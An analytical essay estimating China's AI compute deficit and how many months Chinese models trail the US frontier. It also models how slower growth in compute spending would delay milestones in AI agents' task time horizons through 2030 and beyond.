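ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide.

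| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, came to nearly the same total. The ranges are wide because smuggling and overseas rental leave few public records. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

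Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar shortage. About 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72 per cent in the United States. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Some laboratories have a larger compute deficit. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper lacks the data to compare total budgets more widely, so the position of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (which develops the Kimi models) is less certain. Alibaba designs its own chips, but the 470,000 it had sold were equivalent to only about 70,500 H100s. Moonshot once paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

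The deficit in individual training runs may be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. It finds that the gap in training compute has grown since then, but not dramatically. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind many Claude models, though, so the true gap may be narrower. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. If those were Huawei's 910B or 910C chips, they would equal about 17,000 to 38,000 H100s. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series was 25,000 H100s.

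Counting chips by their arithmetic speed may also overstate what Chinese hardware can do. ChinaTalk doubts that all Chinese chips perform as promised. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up in computing power and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks.

Chinese executives describe compute as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that by January 2026 industry leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that serving customers used most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote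 huge amounts of compute to research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

Lin's point implies that Chinese laboratories can be further behind in research compute than in total compute. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 20 to serve customers, while a Chinese laboratory has 10 and uses 6. The American laboratory has ten times as much compute in total but twenty times as much left for research.

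### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, was 93 days behind the American frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the gap from 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first public closed model to score as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests.

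Several other measures show larger gaps. Most track open-weight models in general, but the best such models are usually Chinese. The estimates in the next table come from Raschka; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026); CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre; and *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Model or group | Measure | Source | Lag in months |
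|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 3 |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Open-weight models | Time horizon | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields, some of them private | CAISI | about 8 |
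| Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

Chinese models have trailed the leading US models by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which the centre chose before seeing the results, it matched GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro did almost as well as OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 97 per cent to 100. But it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting software in other programming languages, and 46 to 79 on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

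scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found a similar spread for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Intelligence Index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi is strong. On the same index, K3.1 Pro even scored 55 at its launch, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported.

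Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test with 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for 20 on average. Cybersecurity isn't always the weaker area, though. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on cyber tasks but only one from December 2025 overall.

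The lag also depends on the date used. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 days by 3 December only because no better open-weight model came out in that month. The lag is 52 days if the release is dated to 23 October, when customers could first use the model online.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The four-month lag on the ECI corresponds to a gap of 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the older average pace of 13 to 16 points a year, the same gap would have meant a lag of six to seven months.

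### The lag that a compute deficit predicts

Suppose that all laboratories know the same methods and differ only in compute. A Chinese laboratory then reaches each level of effective compute later than an American one, by

lag in years = ln(compute deficit) / (ln(annual growth in compute) + ln(annual gain from methods)).

With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold a year, a tenfold compute deficit gives a lag of 2.30 / (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 0.88 years, or about 11 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lag is about seven months.

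| Compute deficit | Lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 7-fold | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 20-fold | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months |

The national compute deficit of about sevenfold would imply a lag of six to nine months, which is consistent with the long-run average lag of seven months. CAISI's figure of eight months is consistent with a deficit of six- to thirteenfold. Raschka's figure of three months is consistent with a deficit of only about two- to threefold, much smaller than any estimate of the difference in total compute.

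Recent acceleration could explain some of this. METR found that Anthropic's capability scores are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If the growth of effective compute has sped up by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold deficit predicts a lag of only four to six months. But that applies only if Chinese laboratories have accelerated too. If AI agents are speeding up research mainly at American laboratories, the gap in capability will widen.

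The formula also shows why a large compute deficit can persist without the lag growing. If Chinese and American compute grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, and so does the lag. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this has happened. Some evidence conflicts with that guess. The Chinese-owned share of the world's compute has decreased, yet several measures of the lag have fallen. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds that the lag of open-weight models peaked near ten months in December 2024 and was 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. If the deficit grew over the same period, something other than compute must have helped Chinese laboratories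 catch up.

The next few years may provide a better test. If the deficit doubled, the lag should grow by two to three months. A large sale of chips to China would test whether a smaller deficit shortens the lag. The Council on Foreign Relations has considered the effect of exporting three million H200s to China in a year, which would roughly double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted.

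### What Chinese laboratories gain from American ones

Distillation is one likely reason the lag is short, because it gives a laboratory some of the benefit of compute that a competitor paid for. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on many of R1's abilities.

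The amount of compute saved by distillation varies greatly with the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics benchmark. Small distilled models also lose much of the original's ability. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 72 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent.

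Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. If it made the gap three times smaller, the predicted lag would fall from 7–11 months to 4–6, close to the lag measured on the broad indices. A laboratory would still need its own compute for reinforcement learning.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much in cyberattacks. American developers put safeguards on their public models against requests for help with cyberattacks, so a competitor would find fewer useful answers to copy.

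Chinese laboratories also benefit from American discoveries. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. The calculation above already assumes that methods spread freely, so these benefits do not explain why the lag is shorter than predicted. But because of them, the lag is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories would do without American research.

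Copying takes time even with plenty of chips. Epoch AI assumes three months for a new training run, plus time to figure out a competitor's method. A lag of about three months could therefore arise between laboratories with equal compute if one copied the other. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in less than two months, so it probably began training before that model came out, though it could have used American models in the later stages. The lags of seven or eight months are harder to explain by copying time alone.

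### Errors in the deficit and the lag

Smuggled and rented chips make the real deficit smaller than one calculated from official sales. Leaving them out would cut ChinaTalk's total by about half and lengthen the predicted lag by two to three months. A short actual lag would then look like strong evidence that compute matters little, when the laboratories had more compute than was counted.

The amount of smuggling is disputed. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Trade records provide evidence of large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

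Some of this compute may be hard to use for training. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk argues that slow connections to overseas data centres rule out large training runs there. The argument about connections is weak because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, not with engineers in China. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

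Training for popular benchmarks makes the measured lag too short. The forum analysis found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. The difference of about four months is as large as the lag on the ECI. American laboratories also train for benchmarks, but this comparison suggests that open-weight developers gain more from it. Distillation can also shorten the measured lag, since it may transfer skill on particular tests better than broad knowledge.

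Unreleased American models bias the lag in the same direction. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but Anthropic did not release Fable 5, which is about as capable, to the public until 9 June. For that generation, measuring from public release could understate the American lead by three and a half months. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American laboratories test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which could account for about a month of the difference.

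### Talent and work on efficiency

Differences in talent could make compute look more important than it is. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. If American laboratories have stronger teams as a result, Chinese laboratories would still lag somewhat even with equal access to chips.

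The shortage may also have encouraged research into saving compute. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections to each other Nvidia had slowed to comply with the controls. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers kept the chips calculating while data moved between them and used a low-precision format for much of the arithmetic. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

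DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when a model is running. A Transformer normally stores a large set of numbers for every token it has read. MLA stores a compressed version and recovers what the model needs from it. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model used 93 per cent less memory for this than an earlier model.

Another of its methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trains a second model to estimate how well the first is likely to do. GRPO has the first model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question, so it doesn't need a second model.

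These savings help, but are too small to cancel a tenfold deficit. In Moonshot's experiments, a new way of connecting a model's layers matched the usual design with 20 per cent less training compute, a saving equal to about a month of progress. Chinese models can also be cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, though its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

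It is unclear how much of this work resulted from the chip shortage, since American laboratories also gain from saving compute. Epoch AI thinks a shortage can push researchers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, but doubts that it makes them more inventive overall, because they can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek does not appear exceptionally efficient in the data of Mertens and colleagues, since its advantage over small developers was much smaller than Microsoft's. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them and restore their lead.

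### A shortage of chips and a shortage of money

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) estimates that capital spending by major American technology companies will rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, while spending by their Chinese counterparts will rise from $57 billion to $118 billion. The American companies would then spend 6.7 times as much in 2026, which is close to the sevenfold difference in national compute. China's six leading AI companies also earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

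The spending gap alone could explain the whole deficit if a dollar bought as much compute in China as in the United States. But Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want, as Liang's remark suggests. Domestic chips cannot quickly replace foreign ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because it lacks advanced memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

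A laboratory short of chips can still hire people and buy data, but one short of money may have to cut back on those too. Chinese companies have faced both shortages, and the available figures are not enough to separate their effects.

American open-weight models offer a rough comparison. Amazon has far more money and better access to chips than Moonshot, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag of about six months can therefore arise without export controls, and other heavy spenders have also failed to lead. This does not show that chips are unimportant, because Amazon may have put little of its compute into Ergo.

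### Following a frontier and advancing one

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese laboratories have repeatedly followed soon after, sometimes by quite different methods. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes R1 as a quick move into reasoning models and Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known methods. In tests by SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released its reasoning model o1.

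A follower knows that a capability is possible and roughly how to reach it, and can use the leader's models to generate training data. A laboratory at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. Mertens and colleagues' finding that methods matter more below the frontier is consistent with this difference.

Even for a follower, the usual measure of lag may be too optimistic. It measures how long ago the leader had the capability that Chinese models have today, rather than how long a Chinese laboratory will take to reach today's frontier. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, although Kimi K3 was then only about five months behind by the usual measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached that level sooner than projected. When it launched in October, it scored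 higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, but Chinese models have compared more favorably on that index than on the ECI.

### A worldwide shortfall with no leader to copy

If funding fell everywhere, American laboratories would have fewer chips too, and no better-funded competitor would be discovering methods for them. Suppose, as in the long-run idea-production model, that methods depend on a laboratory's own research compute and that all its compute grows 4.5-fold a year. A lasting tenfold deficit then delays progress by the time compute takes to grow tenfold:

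ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.53 years, or about 18 months.

This result does not depend on how quickly methods improve, because the shortage delays methods and training compute equally. With access to everyone else's methods, the same shortage causes a delay of only seven to 11 months. In this model, access to a leader's discoveries therefore shortens the delay by roughly seven to 11 months, before counting any benefit from distillation.

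The Chinese lag of three to ten months probably understates the delay from an equally deep worldwide cut. Laboratories could still use existing methods and learn from one another, but together they would make fewer discoveries. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay by offsetting some of the lost funding, whereas export controls make chips more expensive and harder to obtain in China. American laboratories also have talent and working relationships with chip suppliers that many Chinese laboratories lack, which would shorten the delay further.

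Research driven by scarcity would help in both cases, but the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how soon it would help. DeepSeek and Moonshot had several years to adapt and could meanwhile buy H800s and then H20s, whereas a sudden cut would not allow that time.

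## Calculating the delay when spending grows more slowly

A gradual slowdown gives laboratories more time to adapt than a sudden cut does, but the delay keeps growing for as long as spending grows slowly. In a model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025, if R&D compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too, so every milestone takes twice as long to reach.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

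The model starts from the observation that the time horizon of the best AI agents and the compute used for R&D both grew at steady percentage rates between 2019 and 2025. The evidence for steady growth in horizons is fairly good. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares several curves for AI models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

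The data on compute are rougher. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending, excluding inference, from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how much of their capacity it used. OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

Three assumptions connect the two trends. Y is the time horizon, T is training compute, E is experimental compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and R is total R&D compute (T + E).

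| Equation | What it means |
|---|---|
| Y = F(A × T) | Horizon depends only on effective compute. |
| dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ | Experiments improve methods, and each improvement is harder than the last. Neither people nor AI agents limit the pace. |
| T and E are fixed shares of R | A laboratory that gains or loses R&D compute changes training and experiments in the same proportion. |

Write g(X) for the growth rate of X on a logarithmic scale. The top equation then implies

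g(Y) = γ × (g(T) + g(A)),

where γ is the elasticity of horizon with respect to training compute, about 0.454 in the Llama and Qwen comparison. In the long run, the idea-production equation makes methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experiments:

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

Because T and E are fixed shares of R, they both grow at the rate g(R). Substituting gives

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

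Horizon growth is therefore a multiple of compute growth. If both rates have been constant, the multiple has been constant too, and a forecaster can read it off the historical record without measuring γ, λ and β separately:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

The separate estimates give a multiple of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, reasonably close to the value of about 1 in OpenAI's record.

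The historical record cannot confirm the causal part of the argument. The horizon and compute trends could have looked the same if methods had improved regardless of compute. In that case, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about 26 per cent, because it would affect only training compute. The predicted 50 per cent depends on the assumption that experiments alone drive improvements in methods. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable, and they acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity.

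### A milestone five doublings away

Suppose the best agent has a 50 per cent time horizon of five hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.5, and the milestone is a working month of about 160 hours, which is five doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, reaching the milestone takes 35 months, or 70 months if compute growth halves.

METR's most recent published doubling time is shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023. At the faster pace, the milestone is about 21 months away, and halving compute growth moves it to 43 months, so both the wait and the delay are shorter than under the slower trend.

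The next table converts slower compute growth into slower spending growth. It assumes that R&D compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, which matches the horizon doubling every seven months, and that chips give 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year.

| Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Months to the milestone (7-month doubling) | Months to the milestone (4.3-month doubling) |
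|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (the old rate) | 152% a year | 35 | 21 |
| 2.4-fold (three quarters) | 88% | 47 | 29 |
| 1.8-fold (half) | 39% | 70 | 43 |
| 1.35-fold (a quarter) | 4% | 140 | 86 |

Even if spending kept rising by 39 per cent a year, the milestone would take twice as long to reach. If spending stayed almost flat, nearly all the growth in compute would come from cheaper chips, and a milestone three years away would take almost twelve years to reach.

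These figures slightly overstate the delay because progress in methods slows gradually. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment, reasoning that half of it takes only months. With λ and β both equal to 1, including it brings the 70-month milestone forward by about seven months.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

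An agent that completes one-month tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 on this path, compared with 2029 if compute continues on its old trend. The forecast delay for one-week tasks is two years. For one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability, it is seven years.

Later milestones are delayed most because the slowdown affects only the progress still to be made when it begins. An agent that appears before the slowdown is not delayed. An agent that would have taken two more years at the old rate is delayed twice as long as an agent that would have taken one more year. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028.

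| Arrival on the old trend | Arrival after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | None |
| Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 | 1.5 years |
| Mid-2029 | Start of 2034 | 4.5 years |
| Mid-2030 | Start of 2038 | 7.5 years |

Each extra year of progress needed on the old trend adds three years of delay. Requiring higher reliability increases the delay, just as requiring longer tasks does. An agent's 80 per cent horizon takes longer to reach one month than its 50 per cent horizon does, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the date on the old trend. If that date were mid-2030 instead of mid-2029, the arrival would move by four years, from 2034 to 2038.

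### How far the assumptions can bend

The largest risk in the forecast is that returns to compute are flattening. In the main version, γ is constant, so each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. When Whitfill and colleagues instead used the declining elasticity that fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and adjusted λ/β to match OpenAI's past, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If returns flatten, each doubling takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last, while compute is also growing more slowly. They therefore consider the main forecast a lower bound on the delay if returns flatten and an upper bound if returns increase.

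Counting researchers makes much less difference. If laboratories keep hiring at the old rate, the slowdown is 45 per cent, and the milestone in the example arrives after about 64 months instead of 70.

The calculation assumes that training and experiments receive fixed shares of compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that dropping this assumption does no harm if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate anyway, or if a laboratory already divides its compute in proportion to the returns from each. With λ/β at 0.95, the second condition would require a nearly equal split, but final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The assumption therefore holds only if the two kinds of compute keep growing at the same rate.

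A laboratory could choose otherwise. Epoch AI expects that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after their total compute slows, by giving training a larger share. Suppose R&D compute slows from 3.3-fold growth a year to 1.8-fold, but the laboratory keeps its training compute growing 3.3-fold. If training starts with a tenth of the total, the long-run equation gives these results:

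| Year after the slowdown | Training's share of R&D compute | Slowdown in horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 28% |
| 2 | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | 59% | 45% |

In the fourth year, the training budget would exceed all of the laboratory's R&D compute. Shifting compute to training can therefore lessen the effect of a two-year slowdown, but it does little to prevent delay to a milestone ten years away. The laboratory would also run fewer experiments in the meantime, which enters the long-run equation only as slower growth in methods.

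### Spending in 2026

OpenAI's plans have changed more than once since the projection used in the forecast. In February 2026, it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the 43 per cent increase may come from including infrastructure, which the February figure did not mention. Spending then accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 net cash outflow will be well above forecasts.

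Even the larger plan implies slower growth than in the past. If OpenAI spends about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and raises that by the same percentage every year, it would need to raise it by about 64 per cent a year to spend $856 billion over five years. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow 2.1-fold a year. Since OpenAI's horizons and compute have grown at about the same rate, the model predicts the horizon would double every 11 months. Under the $600 billion plan, it would double every 13 months.

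| Plan | Growth in spending | Growth in compute | Months to a milestone five doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 152% a year | 3.3-fold a year | 35 |
| $856 billion | 64% | 2.1-fold | 55 |
| $600 billion | 45% | 1.9-fold | 66 |

An extra $256 billion would bring the milestone forward by about 11 months. The calculation counts all the planned spending as R&D, but some of it pays for serving customers. If that share grew, R&D compute would grow more slowly than assumed in the table.

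These plans also depend on outside money. In July, OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030, less than it had expected in May, even though its planned spending on compute had risen since February. Stan says this is because partners finance much of the construction. The plan also assumes that revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

### Horizons in 2026

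Compute growth did not slow in 2026, so that year was not a test of the model's main prediction. While compute kept growing, horizons rose considerably faster than the old trend.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for faster recent progress. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative, but warned that the true horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

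Since May, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, describes capabilities as both improving and harder to measure. So nobody can directly check whether the horizon doubled every four months or every seven through the rest of 2026.

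The acceleration began before 2026. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. Epoch AI dates a similar acceleration in the ECI to April 2024.

Growth in compute alone does not explain a doubling time of 130.8 days, which means that the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. If compute and horizon still grew at the same rate, R&D compute would also have to grow sevenfold a year, but OpenAI's total computing power rose only about fourfold a year through 2025. OpenAI could have increased its research compute faster than its total, but it could not have sustained sevenfold growth for long that way.

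Measurement errors are unlikely to account for much of the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the milestone in the example would be about eight months further away on the seven-month trend, and halving compute growth would add another eight months.

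Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could have made progress look too fast while models were in the easier range, but it cannot explain the rapid growth that followed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes in October 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours 13 months later, which is one doubling every four months in the harder range. Both time horizon estimates have wide error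 margins.

### What the faster pace does to the delay

If something besides compute growth caused part of the acceleration, slower spending growth would cause a shorter delay than the proportional model predicts. Suppose fourfold annual growth in compute makes the horizon grow fourfold a year, and another source multiplies it by a further 1.73, for a total of about sevenfold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year while the other source continues, the horizon still grows about 3.5-fold a year. The milestone five doublings away would then take 33 months to reach instead of 21. That is a delay of 12 months, compared with the 21-month delay the proportional model predicts.

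Whether the other source would continue depends on what it is. If it is reinforcement learning, which is one candidate, the extra pace would fade even with full funding. Laboratories could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their compute, but once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute. Progress would then depend again on how fast compute grows.

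Automated research is the other main candidate, and it directly contradicts the model, because Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no self-sustaining loop of AI-driven research. They say that their model holds only until such a loop begins. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it may begin soon. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, all of these forecasters concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. If they are right, the model would stop applying before the slowdown it predicts for 2028.

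There is also evidence that horizons on real work have grown more slowly than horizons on METR's benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 35 months at a seven-month doubling time. A laboratory that cares about its own research tasks may be that much further from any given milestone than the benchmark implies. Halving compute growth would add another 35 months.

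### Whether the years to 2030 are decisive

The same arithmetic supports a well-known argument that advanced AI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar one in *The case for AGI by 2030* in 2025. They argue that progress has been fast because spending on AI started small and could multiply quickly, and that spending cannot keep multiplying once it takes up a noticeable share of the world economy.

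Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 per cent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. By 2032 it would reach a fifth of the world economy. Growth must slow well before then unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. Epoch AI also notes that Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 was met with disbelief.

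Suppose that compute follows its old trend until the end of 2030, and that spending then grows by only 5 per cent a year while chips improve by 30 per cent a year. In the proportional model, the horizon doubles every seven months before 2031 and every 27 months afterwards. The four years to the end of 2030 contain seven doublings, enough to lengthen the horizon from 16 hours to a working year. The next seven doublings take more than 15 years. A forecaster who has no idea how many doublings advanced AI requires should therefore think it about four times as likely to arrive in any given year before 2031 as in any given year soon after. The next few years are unusually important for this reason, but there is still a substantial chance that advanced AI arrives later.

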